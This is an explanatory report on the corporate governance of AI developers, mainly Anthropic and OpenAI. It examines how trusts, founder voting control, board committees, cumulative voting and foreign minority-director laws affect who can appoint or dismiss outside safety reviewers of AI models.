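Published accounts describe no way for shareholders or directors to remove an individual trustee. If one-year terms still apply, the other trustees could presumably decline to reappoint a colleague. The company can enforce the trust's founding agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this right as a concern, but a right to enforce the agreement doesn't necessarily include a right to replace trustees.

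Anthropic's trustees elect directors, who supervise management, so choosing trustees "in consultation with the company" gives management some influence over its own oversight. Anthropic has a practical reason to want consultation, since a trust in conflict with the company from the start would be of little use. Management can state its preferences but can't impose a candidate, because the trustees make the final choice.

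Mowshowitz complains instead that the trust looks designed for good corporate governance but not for AI safety. The current trustees' careers largely support his view. Cuéllar helped lead a California working group on frontier AI models, but none of the four is known for technical work on AI. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left in 2024 for a government post. Trustees without a technical background can still judge whether directors are doing their jobs, but they depend more on outside reviewers to determine whether a model is safe.

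#### Ending the trust

In 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) defended this power as a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful. The Effective Altruism Forum post raised the concern that such a power might make the trust worthless, because the investors it was meant to resist could abolish it.

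At the listed company, by contrast, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Any one founder can therefore block the dissolution, even if outside investors want it.

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, objects that the founders and employees, who have the most to gain from overriding the trust, could still do so together. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, they could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". A delay that lowered the share price would cost all of them money. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though individual holdings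 must vary enormously.

Employees matter in this scenario because their Class E shares carry votes on special matters. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the Class F share counted in the ballot at its usual 50.1%, the founders wouldn't need the employees, so that share presumably carries less weight there or doesn't count at all. The published accounts don't include the vote weighting.

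Such an alliance would be harder to form than Tallarita's remark might suggest, because the rules require all seven founders to agree and a decision to abolish a safety body would be very public. According to Mowshowitz, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have promised to give away the most have the most votes. The founders have pledged 80% of their holdings. These pledges weaken the financial motive but don't remove it, since a founder who gives away 80% of $20 billion keeps $4 billion, and people often want their charities to be rich as well.

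Requiring unanimity also protects the trust less when the group rarely splits. The seven left OpenAI together, and The Straits Times describes them as still united more than five years later. They are close colleagues and would hear the same arguments about competitors catching up, so they are more likely to agree than seven strangers would be.

The founders might never need to use the power. Trustees who know they can lose their jobs may avoid a fight over an evaluator's access and save their influence for something larger. Outsiders would not see this restraint, because the directors would never raise the matter.

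#### The case for the design

The best argument for letting someone overrule the trustees comes from companies where nobody could. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of an academic paper from before the listing, describes how the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override the company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to continue the sales that the directors had hoped to end.

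The paper's second case is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, apparently in part for safety-related reasons. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend after the firing asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. The paper gives a reason to believe him, describing the supermajority rule as a "kill switch" that should deter Anthropic's trustees from going too far.

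Tallarita's criticism and the paper's praise both largely concern the trust's need to keep somebody else's goodwill. The paper treats that need as a safeguard against reckless trustees, but Tallarita thinks it also offers a way round conscientious ones. Both are probably right about the incentive it creates. Since the paper appeared, though, the power to override the trust has moved from a supermajority of investors to the founders and whoever votes with them. The trustees now mainly have to avoid alienating the people who run the company, which is a worse arrangement for a body that may have to protect a reviewer from them.

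Anthropic also defends the founders' control, describing them in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Class F share makes an unwanted takeover more difficult, as does Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Gadinis told the Associated Press that when Musk offered to buy Twitter for far more than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors' duties to shareholders left them little room to refuse, even if they doubted that he would police the platform fairly. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer on behalf of the public.

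So far the trust and the founders have mostly agreed. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws, from general release. Gadinis credits the delay partly to that agreement and adds that Anthropic believed at the time that it was ahead of its competitors. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed with selected partners. Nobody outside the company has seen the trust and the founders openly disagree about a release. The rules on the seventh seat and on ending the trust would matter most if they did.

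#### The committees

Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave pay and nominations to them. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies, in which a single person, group or company has more than half the votes for electing directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of its board, according to a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee, whose consent the trust needs for the seventh director.

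Anthropic hasn't fully used the exemption. Most of its board is independent, as are all the members of its audit and compensation committees. The audit committee had to be independent because the federal rules on who may hire a financial auditor also apply to controlled companies, but no such rule covers a safety committee.

Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk. At the time of the listing documents, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board, according to Anthropic's announcement. The trust also appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who is now the lead independent director. Liddell presumably holds another of the trust's seats, since the three seats decided by Founder LLC belonged to the two Amodeis and someone Anthropic hadn't yet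 named.

The trust could therefore remove Narasimhan from the board, and probably Liddell, unless he has the seventh seat. But the full board normally chooses committee members. If Anthropic follows that practice, four directors could take Narasimhan, one of the committee's two members, off the committee while he remained on the board, and the trust couldn't put him back by itself.

The committee has no publicly documented right to choose or dismiss evaluators. Anthropic could add one fairly easily. It could also require the trust's directors to consent before anyone removed a committee member or ended an evaluator's work, which would avoid the problem of the seventh seat.

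#### After the founders

Founder LLC is temporary. Once two or fewer of the co-founders or their successors remain, the Class F share starts to expire after a transition period, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Once the Class F share is gone, public investors would slowly gain real influence over the seats that the founders now control. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, so investors could replace only about a third of the directors each year at normal elections. Companies once used such staggered boards mainly to stop hostile takeovers, but in this century most large American companies have switched to electing every director each year. A staggered board affects a reviewer in the same way as founder control, but less strongly, because it gives directors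 time to stand by an unpopular reviewer or keep a lenient one.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust's Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to the company's public benefit purpose. Its rules would still require directors to follow that purpose. But directors decide what it requires in each case, and an owner who could choose most of them could choose people who interpret it loosely.

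### OpenAI

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, but its shareholders have even less say over its board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director and can veto major transactions. When this structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from its right to appoint directors rather than the size of its stake.

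#### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both have attorneys general who supervise charities. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company without caps on investors' profits. They agreed on conditions, which Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* describes:

- Only the nonprofit may appoint and remove the company's directors.
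- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits or any other interest.
- The Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model, and can stop its release.
- Zico Kolter, who leads the committee, may not sit on the company's board.
- The nonprofit can obtain certain information from the company, and has access to its models, staff and advanced research.

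Obsolete, which follows the company closely and has criticised it, called the outcome a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. The governance terms matter more for outside reviewers. If a reviewer's tests would delay a model by three months, OpenAI's directors are not allowed to weigh the lost revenue against the safety benefit, as Anthropic's directors can. A director could still oppose the tests by calling them badly designed, and it would be difficult to prove that money was the real reason. Investors would have little reason to sue over a decision that made them richer, so enforcement depends mostly on the two attorneys general.

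The conditions don't give the attorneys general a say in who reviews OpenAI's models. They also don't specify whether the committee or management hires an embedded assessor. In November OpenAI announced the assessors as a company decision and gave Transluce a right to bring disputes to the committee.

#### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee is part of the Foundation's board. It can block any of the company's actions relating to safety and security, according to the academic paper on Ben & Jerry's. That power would seem to include ordering managers to restore a reviewer's access and halting a release until the reviewer has finished. Anthropic hasn't publicly given its own committee comparable power.

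Kolter is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI made the committee an independent board committee in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. OpenAI may have changed the membership since.

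Most of the committee's members probably also help run the company. According to the same paper, the Foundation appointed all of its directors except Kolter to the company's board, and the attorneys general required that exception. His colleagues on the committee are Foundation directors, so they sit on both boards. At the company they approve budgets and plans that depend on releasing models, and on the committee they may have to stop those releases. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the company is doing without waiting to be told.

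The Foundation's board can replace the committee's members, and that board chooses its own members. Shareholders have no vote on either. Altman, the chief executive, was on the Foundation's board when the new structure began, so he had a say over who oversees safety. He couldn't have replaced Kolter alone, but a majority of the Foundation's directors could have done so without asking any shareholder, employee or regulator. A fixed term for the committee's chair, or a requirement to publish reasons for a removal, would make such a change harder to make quietly.

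#### Formal and actual power

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit directors had formal control of the company and used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees held valuable equity, Microsoft pressed for Altman's return, and the directors had no support outside the board. They came under pressure to resign and lost control in less than a week.

Despite that episode, the committee might succeed in halting a release. Delaying a model is a smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, the committee's authority is now in writing, and the attorneys general are watching. But its members will remember how quickly the staff turned against the last directors to defy management. An outside reviewer's published report could help them, because staff and investors are more likely to accept a delay when they can read the reasons for it.

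#### Before a listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing, NPR reports, but Altman said in September that it had delayed those plans. OpenAI hasn't announced any change to the Foundation's powers for the listing. Unless those powers change, people who buy its shares won't be able to elect its board. OpenAI would probably also qualify as a controlled company, and could then have fewer independent directors than exchanges normally require.

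The academic paper predicts that other companies will copy Anthropic's kill switch, given what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. If OpenAI goes public, its investors might want one too. Adding one would weaken the nonprofit's sole authority over directors, so the attorneys general would have reason to object, and a reviewer's supporters would have reason to want them to.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

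The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX control their companies through shares with extra votes, as in the earlier example of a company with two classes of shares. None of the three has a trust or foundation above its board. The figures below date from 2025, and share sales, gifts and new shares will have shifted them a little. The SpaceX figures predate its purchase of xAI and its listing, both in 2026.

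| Company | Controller | Part of the votes | Who can replace the directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | Zuckerberg alone |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half together | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% | Musk alone |

Zuckerberg owned roughly 13% of Meta in 2025, but held about 60% of the votes because almost all of his shares carry ten votes each. Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX, which would have given him a great deal of influence even with one vote per share, but not a guaranteed majority.

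Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Page and Brin hold most of Class B, and each votes his own shares. If they disagreed about a director, neither could win alone, and the other shareholders would decide the election. If Anthropic's founders split four to three, the other shareholders still couldn't decide it, because Founder LLC casts its whole 50.1% for the majority's choice.

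None of the three companies appears to have a board committee devoted to AI safety. Google, Meta and xAI promised in the White House Accord to have an independent board committee receive their outside auditors' reports, which could be an existing audit committee. The controlling shareholder could replace the committee's members at the next annual election of directors, or sooner by asking a loyal board to reassign them. Independent directors at these companies may well resist pressure from management, but those who also resist the founder need the founder's votes to keep their seats.

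Meta's handling of child safety shows that a controlling shareholder can hold out against other shareholders for years. The Straits Times reports that the company long resisted activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, and that in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns. The activists couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, so they couldn't elect a director who shared their concerns.

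Meta also has the best example of a committee with some protection from its controller. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission and agreed to create a board committee on privacy. Independent directors nominate the committee's members, and only a supermajority of the board can remove them. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter, and the Commission can approve or remove the assessor. Zuckerberg's votes still determine who is on the board as a whole, but he can't quietly replace a difficult committee member with a friendlier one between annual meetings. Meta accepted these terms without changing its share classes or giving up founder control.

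## Would cumulative voting give minority shareholders a seat?

Under straight voting, a shareholder with 50.1% of the votes fills every board seat. Under cumulative voting, each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and its holder may put them all on one candidate, so a large enough minority can elect a director. At Anthropic this would probably give outside shareholders one director. That director couldn't choose a safety reviewer alone, but could have more influence than one vote in seven usually carries because of how Anthropic's board divides.

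### Counting the votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares and three seats to fill, and one group holds 55 shares and a rival group holds 45. Under straight voting, the larger group wins each seat by 55 to 45.

Under cumulative voting, the majority has 165 votes and the minority has 135. The minority wins a seat by putting all 135 votes on one candidate. To keep that candidate out, the majority would have to give three other candidates more than 135 votes each, which would take over 405 votes.

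The minority can't guarantee itself a second seat. If it splits its 135 votes 68 and 67 between two candidates, the majority can beat both by giving 83 and 82 of its 165 votes to two of its own. But the majority has to plan for this. If it tries to win all three seats by spreading its votes evenly over three candidates, each gets 55, and the minority wins two seats despite holding fewer shares.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let *S* be the number of shares voted, *D* the number of seats and *X* the minority's shares. To elect *n* directors, the minority divides its *XD* votes equally among *n* candidates. The majority can keep one of them out only by getting *D* − *n* + 1 of its own candidates to at least the same total. It has (*S* − *X*)*D* votes to share among them, so the minority is sure of *n* seats when

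*XD*/*n* > (*S* − *X*)*D*/(*D* − *n* + 1),

which simplifies to

*X* > *nS*/(*D* + 1).

The smallest holding that secures *n* seats is *nS*/(*D* + 1), rounded down, plus one share. In the example, that means 26 shares for one seat, 51 for two and 76 for all three. The extra share is needed because 25 would produce a tie. Where some shares carry more votes than others, *S* and *X* are numbers of votes instead of shares.

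### Anthropic's three seats

Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote, including for the three seats that the trust doesn't elect, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The figures below are calculated as if Anthropic adopted cumulative voting and changed nothing else.

Under cumulative voting for three seats, a group needs more than 25% of the votes to win one seat and more than 50% to win two. Class A shareholders have 49.9%, so if they all backed the same candidate, they would win one seat and fall just short of the votes needed for a second. Under straight voting, they would win none.

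But the Class A shareholders include the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own shares at about 1.6% of the total vote after the listing, or 11.2% for all seven. Each founder can vote those shares freely, whatever Founder LLC does, but it would be odd to count them with the minority. Without them, the minority has about 38.7% of the vote, which is still enough for one seat. The founders have about 61%, somewhat more than the 57% implied by pre-listing estimates of their stakes.

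#### Turnout

Low turnout hurts only the outside shareholders. Anthropic sets the weight of Founder LLC's share on a fixed date before each vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so the share doesn't shrink when other holders don't vote. If the founders cast all of their 61.3%, outside shareholders need a little over 20.4 points to win a seat, which is about 53% of all the votes they hold, all cast for one candidate. If only 70% of the outside votes were cast, 82% of those would have to go to one candidate to guarantee the seat.

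Individual investors in American companies typically vote only about 30% of their shares, while large institutions vote most of theirs, so a few big funds would decide whether the minority won any seats. Anthropic's employees also own many of the outside shares, and some would presumably side with management. Someone would also have to find a candidate and pay for a campaign, and a fund with 1% of the votes may not think that worth the money.

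#### Other ways of dividing the seats

The number of seats filled in each election matters as much as the number of shares held. If shareholders elected all seven of Anthropic's directors together, with no seats set aside for the trust, winning one seat would take just over 12.5% of the shares. Electing directors in yearly groups would raise that threshold, because each election would fill fewer seats.

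| Hypothetical election | Votes needed for one seat | Seats for 49.9% | Seats for 38.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seats, straight voting | Over 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Three seats, cumulative voting | Over 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Seven seats together, cumulative voting | Over 12.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Seven seats in yearly groups of three, two and two, cumulative voting | Over 25% in the first year, over 33.3% in the others | 3 over three years | 3 over three years |
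| Three seats, one each year, cumulative voting | Over 50% | 0 | 0 |

Electing directors in yearly groups doesn't change how many seats a large minority wins here, but a smaller minority wins fewer. A group with 30% of the votes would win two of seven seats in a single election but only one if the elections were spread over three years. A group with 20% would drop from one seat to none.

The last row could apply to Anthropic once the founders' special share has ended and the board has split into groups elected in different years. Libnanews reports that the share ends 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. If the trust kept its four seats and the other three came up one at a time, cumulative voting would work the same way as straight voting, because shareholders can't combine votes from several seats when only one is being filled. Each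 of those seats would then be decided by whichever Class A shareholders could agree and form a majority.

Outsiders have one other way to win a seat, and it needs no change in the voting method. When Founder LLC's members can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes, provided enough Class A votes are cast. The seven founders can't tie if all of them vote, but they could if only six do. Outsiders hold more than three quarters of the Class A votes, so if they all voted the same way, a tie among the founders would let them fill all three seats under straight voting.

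Cumulative voting would change the boards of the other founder-controlled companies too. On a hypothetical board of ten elected together, winning one seat takes about 9.1% of the votes. Based on 2025 voting figures, outside shareholders could win four seats at Meta and two at SpaceX. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin have only just over half the votes, outside shareholders could win five, which could deadlock the board. The same risk exists at any company with an even number of seats and an owner who holds a slim majority of the votes.

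### What Delaware law allows

Anthropic is a Delaware company, and so is OpenAI's business. Section 214, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*, lets a company adopt cumulative voting by putting it in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. If the charter doesn't mention it, shareholders don't have it, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 214* likewise describes it as an option the company has to choose. By default, under section 216, each share votes once for each seat, and the candidates with the most votes win.

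In *Standard Scale and Supply Corp. v. Chappel* (1928), some shareholders had voted cumulatively although the charter didn't allow it. The Supreme Court of Delaware accepted that their ballots should count as straight ballots for the people named on them.

Section 214 also allows a charter to limit cumulative voting to "elections held under specified circumstances". A developer could, for example, allow it only at the first election after the company dismisses an outside reviewer early. That would give shareholders a way to respond to the dismissal, while the founders would keep their usual control the rest of the time. No developer appears to have tried this.

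#### Keeping the seat

A minority director would be of little use if the controller could remove them soon afterwards. Delaware law normally lets a majority of the votes remove a director without cause, unless directors serve staggered terms. If a company has cumulative voting, section 141(k) also protects an individual director from removal without cause when the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director cumulatively. On a board of three, that takes just over a quarter of the votes. The majority can still remove the entire board at once, but the minority could elect its candidate again at the next election.

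The controller could also support a smaller board, which raises the share of votes needed to win each seat, or repeal cumulative voting altogether. Repeal would take a charter amendment, which normally needs the board's approval and then a majority of the votes, and Founder LLC has that majority. Cumulative voting would therefore last only if the charter also required a larger vote, or minority approval, to repeal it. Outside shareholders also can't put cumulative voting into the charter unless the board and the controller agree.

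#### What the developers' charters provide

None of the large AI developers appears to grant cumulative voting. Meta and Alphabet have told investors that their charters don't provide for it. OpenAI's shareholders don't elect directors, so cumulative voting wouldn't apply to them.

Anthropic's warning to investors is good evidence that it uses straight voting. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, the company says buyers of Class A shares can't change the outcome of a director election "regardless of how they vote", which would be false with cumulative voting for three seats.

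### From a seat to a reviewer

A board seat alone wouldn't give minority shareholders much say over who reviews the company's models, because boards normally decide by a majority of the directors at the meeting. A single director can't create or join a safety committee, hire a reviewer or stop a reviewer's dismissal without other directors' votes.

Suppose minority shareholders at Northgate, the invented developer, elect a retired engineer to its board of seven. In November, Northgate's managers decide to let the contract with its reviewer, Larch, run out. They don't need a board vote to let it expire, so the engineer has no motion to oppose. At the next meeting she proposes renewing the contract and loses six to one. Northgate signs with a different reviewer in January.

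Because she has a seat, management has still had to explain the decision to a director who wouldn't accept a vague reason, and the minutes record her objection. If she resigns over it, she can also make the dispute public. Under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a listed company must disclose when a director leaves because of a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and must file any letter the director writes about it. The rule on departing financial auditors is similar, but a director can use this one to draw attention to how the company treated someone else.

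She might have more influence if Northgate's charter also gave her a place on the committee that hires reviewers. On a committee of three, she would need only one other vote for a majority, and her colleagues would find it hard to argue that they hadn't had time to read Larch's report.

#### Why one seat could count for more at Anthropic

If Anthropic's seven directors voted in blocs, the trust and the founders would have three votes each, and the remaining director would decide their disputes.

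Cumulative voting would replace one of the founders' three directors with a minority director. The trust's three directors would then need only one more vote for a majority of four, and it could come from any other director. The founders' two would need both the seventh director and the minority director to defeat the trust. In the earlier example, where management ended an evaluator's access and the trust's directors wanted to restore it, the minority director could supply the missing vote. Most of the power the founders lost would therefore go to the trust, and a smaller part to outside shareholders.

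This assumes that the board votes on the evaluator's access in the first place, and that the directors do vote in blocs.

#### A seat with a veto

Before Anthropic's listing, its investors had their own board seat and other protections. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes a board on which holders of preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. If that director didn't approve certain new issues of shares, the investors received protection against dilution. An earlier version of the charter went further, requiring either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve matters listed in a confidential agreement.

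Those investors had billions of dollars at stake and good lawyers, and they evidently thought one vote in seven wasn't enough. A similar right could protect a reviewer if the charter required the minority director's consent to end a review early. The director could then stop a dismissal without winning over three colleagues, but still couldn't make the company choose a good reviewer.

The charter that loops describes also let the chief executive break ties on the board. If the listed company has kept that rule, a minority director who helped produce a tie against management would still lose the vote.

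### The American experience

Illinois's 1870 constitution made cumulative voting compulsory for companies and also adopted it for elections to the lower house of the state legislature. Delegates worried about controlling shareholders who ran railways for their own benefit. Other states followed, and by about 1950 some 20 required it for companies.

By the early 1990s, only about six states still required cumulative voting, and few large companies were incorporated in them, according to Gordon's *Institutions as Relational Investors* (1994). Gordon links the decline to managers' dislike of the contested elections of the 1950s and to competition among states for companies that could easily incorporate elsewhere. A single state that tried to impose cumulative voting on AI developers today would face the same competition, because a company can move its legal home without moving its offices.

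In one of those contests, in 1955, the financier Louis Wolfson tried to take over Montgomery Ward, a Chicago retailer whose elderly chairman, Sewell Avery, had refused for years to open new stores. The company elected only three of its nine directors each year, which weakened cumulative voting because a seat took more than 25% of the votes. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right to cumulative voting in the Illinois constitution. With all nine seats open at once, the threshold fell to just over 10%, and Wolfson's side won three. Avery left within weeks, although the management side still had six directors. The campaign had put him under pressure for months, so losing the three seats may not be why he left.

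#### Do investors value it?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from Bhagat and Brickley's *Cumulative Voting* (1984), which studied companies whose managers proposed to abolish cumulative voting or weaken it, for example by electing only some of the directors each year. The companies' share prices fell slightly on average when the proposals became known, so investors seem to have valued the right.

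Investors may also have been reacting to what the proposal revealed about management. Executives who try to weaken minority voting may be expecting a fight with shareholders, which is bad news in itself. The finding is also of limited use for companies like Meta or Anthropic. A minority seat can be the first step towards a takeover, which shareholders usually profit from, but it can't lead to control at a company that already has a controller. The right might therefore be worth less to investors there. A higher share price also isn't evidence of better safety oversight.

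### Would a minority seat help?

The case for a minority seat is that a director elected by minority shareholders can ask an awkward question about a reviewer without risking the seat, whereas Meta's independent directors need Mark Zuckerberg's votes to keep theirs. Even one minority-elected director makes it harder for directors who owe their seats to the same founder to settle everything in advance.

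Opponents reply that the founder's allies on the board will still settle matters in advance, just without the minority director. This happens on divided boards, and Delaware law can do little to prevent it. The minority director would have less influence but could still vote, have objections recorded in the minutes and resign publicly.

Leaks are a more serious concern at an AI developer than at a retailer. Directors may learn about unreleased models and security flaws, and a director with ties to a rival or a foreign government could do serious damage. American antitrust law already bars a person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors, and a charter could require security checks for every director. The checks would also need to apply to the founder's nominees. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard found that its boardroom leaks came from George Keyworth, a long-serving director whom the board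 had nominated.

The harder objection is that minority shareholders may not want stricter reviews. Many bought their shares to make money, and they lose some when a reviewer delays a model by three months. Cumulative voting lets any group with enough votes elect a director, whatever its reasons. At Anthropic, shareholders with a quarter of the votes could elect either a safety researcher or a fund manager who thinks none of the six METR employees with company laptops should have them. Google and Amazon, which have the most obvious commercial interests, couldn't use their Class N shares to vote for either.

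Shareholders with a longer view might still prefer the researcher. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy could lose far more from an AI disaster than it would gain from an early release. But the fund would have to persuade enough other shareholders to put their votes on the same candidate, and some of them may own little besides Anthropic shares.

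## Where do laws give minorities a say over directors and auditors?

Delaware allows cumulative voting only if a company's charter provides for it, so outside shareholders at a controlled company get it only if the controller agrees. Laws or listing rules in Italy, Israel, Britain and South Korea leave less to the controller by giving other shareholders a part in choosing some directors. European law also restricts the dismissal of auditors and lets a minority of shareholders challenge auditors in court.

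### The case against directors chosen by the controller

Lawmakers in many countries rely on independent directors to approve decisions in which the controller's interests conflict with those of other shareholders, such as the controller's own pay. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that these directors have little reason to resist the controller. A director of a controlled company needs the controller's support to get and keep the seat. Other shareholders can't reward directors who protect their interests or remove those who don't.

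The controller doesn't have to threaten directors, since they can work out that they could be dropped for opposing it. A controller with good lawyers will give some other reason for dropping a difficult director. Bebchuk and Hamdani borrow a comparison from Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, who likened the controller to a huge gorilla set on taking all the remaining fruit and the independent directors to small chimpanzees unable to stop it.

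Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that ordinary independent directors do too little to justify the trust that courts and lawmakers place in them when the controller has a conflict of interest. They accept that professional pride and legal duties also influence directors, and they cite studies from South Korea, India and elsewhere suggesting that such directors can raise the value of controlled companies.

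Bebchuk and Hamdani propose that a few directors should answer to minority shareholders as well as to the controller. Shareholders decide on a director's first appointment, re-election and removal. The minority could have no say, a veto or the only say on each decision, which makes 27 possible combinations. Bebchuk and Hamdani regard a veto at all three stages as the minimum, but see good reasons to go further. In one version, the controller and the minority must both accept a new director. The minority alone then decides on re-election, and the controller can't remove the director without the minority's consent.

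A board would have at least two of these directors, but they would never be a majority. They would have a decisive role only where the controller has a conflict of interest, so the controller could still run the business.

Bebchuk and Hamdani prefer their system to cumulative voting, which lets one large investor elect a director whom most other outside shareholders oppose. Under their system, that investor would need the support of a majority of the minority shareholders.

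### Four national models

The four countries use different combinations of rules. The table covers companies listed on their stock markets, with some exceptions for size and type of listing.

| Position | Who chooses | Term | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: minority director | Backers of the most popular losing slate | Up to three years | A majority of all shareholders, who may owe damages through the company if they lack just cause |
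| Italy: chair of the statutory auditors | Backers of the most popular losing slate | Three years | Shareholders, but only for just cause and with a court's approval |
| Israel: two external directors | The controller and the minority at first; the minority alone can re-elect | Three years, normally up to three times | A court, or shareholders with minority approval, on limited grounds |
| Britain: independent directors of controlled companies | All shareholders and the minority, in two counts; all shareholders alone in a later vote | Usually one year | A simple majority of all shareholders |
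| South Korea: two audit-committee members | All shareholders, with each holder's votes capped at 3% | Up to three years | Two thirds of the votes at a meeting, under the same cap |

#### Italy

Italian companies elect directors by list voting, in which shareholders vote for competing slates and at least one seat goes to a slate other than the winning one. Diligent's *Italian activists face unique battle for board seats* puts the stake needed to submit a slate at 0.5% to 4.5%, depending on the company's market value. Investors can pool their shares to reach it. The minority slate must have no direct or indirect link with the winning slate, since a controlling shareholder could otherwise submit two slates and win every seat.

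The minority also gets at least one seat on the board of statutory auditors, whose chair comes from a minority slate. This small group, separate from the directors and the outside audit firm, checks whether management obeys the law and keeps proper controls. Its members attend the directors' meetings and can demand information from them.

The statutory auditors also recommend an outside audit firm for the shareholders to vote on. The firm normally serves a single nine-year term and can't be reappointed for at least four years afterward. A minority-elected chair therefore helps choose a reviewer that doesn't have to seek early renewal. But the chair usually has only one of three votes on the recommendation, and the controlling shareholder can outvote everyone else at the shareholders' meeting.

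In 2024 Italy changed the rules for a different kind of slate, put forward by the outgoing board. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Outgoing Board’s Slate* (2026) reports that 52 listed companies allowed such slates by the end of 2020, before any law dealt with them. Under the new law, two thirds of the directors must approve the slate, and it must contain a third more names than there are seats. If the slate wins, shareholders vote again on each name.

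The reform gives the minority more seats when the board's slate wins. If the other slates together get no more than 20% of the votes, the top two of them share at least 20% of the seats. If they get more than 20%, they generally receive seats in proportion to their votes, though the board's slate normally keeps a majority. On a board of ten, two losing slates with 12% of the votes between them would get two seats. If one had 20% of the votes and the other 10%, they would get two seats and one seat respectively.

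The committee that oversees controls and risk, the closest thing most boards have to a safety committee, must then have an independent chair from one of the losing slates. But a controller can avoid these extra rights by submitting its own slate as a shareholder, which leaves the minority with only its one guaranteed seat.

The second vote has annoyed some investors. A critic quoted in Gulf Today's *Italy overhauls its corporate and financial laws* (2026) says it encourages "punitive, disruptive behaviour", because shareholders who opposed the board's slate can help decide which of its candidates are elected. The government replies that directors shouldn't be able to reappoint themselves indefinitely without shareholder oversight.

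A broader reform of Italian company law took effect on 29 April 2026. It kept list voting, and Pirelli's *Fascicolo normativa* (2026) referred shareholders to the same articles for the tyre maker's board election in June. But the draft described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Listed Companies and Corporate Governance* (2025) would let newly listed companies switch to cumulative voting on individual candidates, in some cases with no guaranteed minority director. A country may therefore relax even a well-established minority right to attract new listings. One objection in a parliamentary debate, recorded in Commissioni riunite II e VI's *Pareri delle Commissioni parlamentari 17 febbraio 2026* (2026), was that the reform strengthens controlling shareholders too much.

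#### Israel

Israel comes closest to the combination that Bebchuk and Hamdani describe, partly because they helped design it. Hamdani chaired a government committee on the subject from 2006 to 2008, and Bebchuk advised it. Each public company must have at least two external directors, who can't have ties to the controller. According to the OECD, an official committee found that buyers in Israel paid about 27% extra for a controlling stake, more than double the global average, which suggests that control brought benefits other shareholders didn't get.

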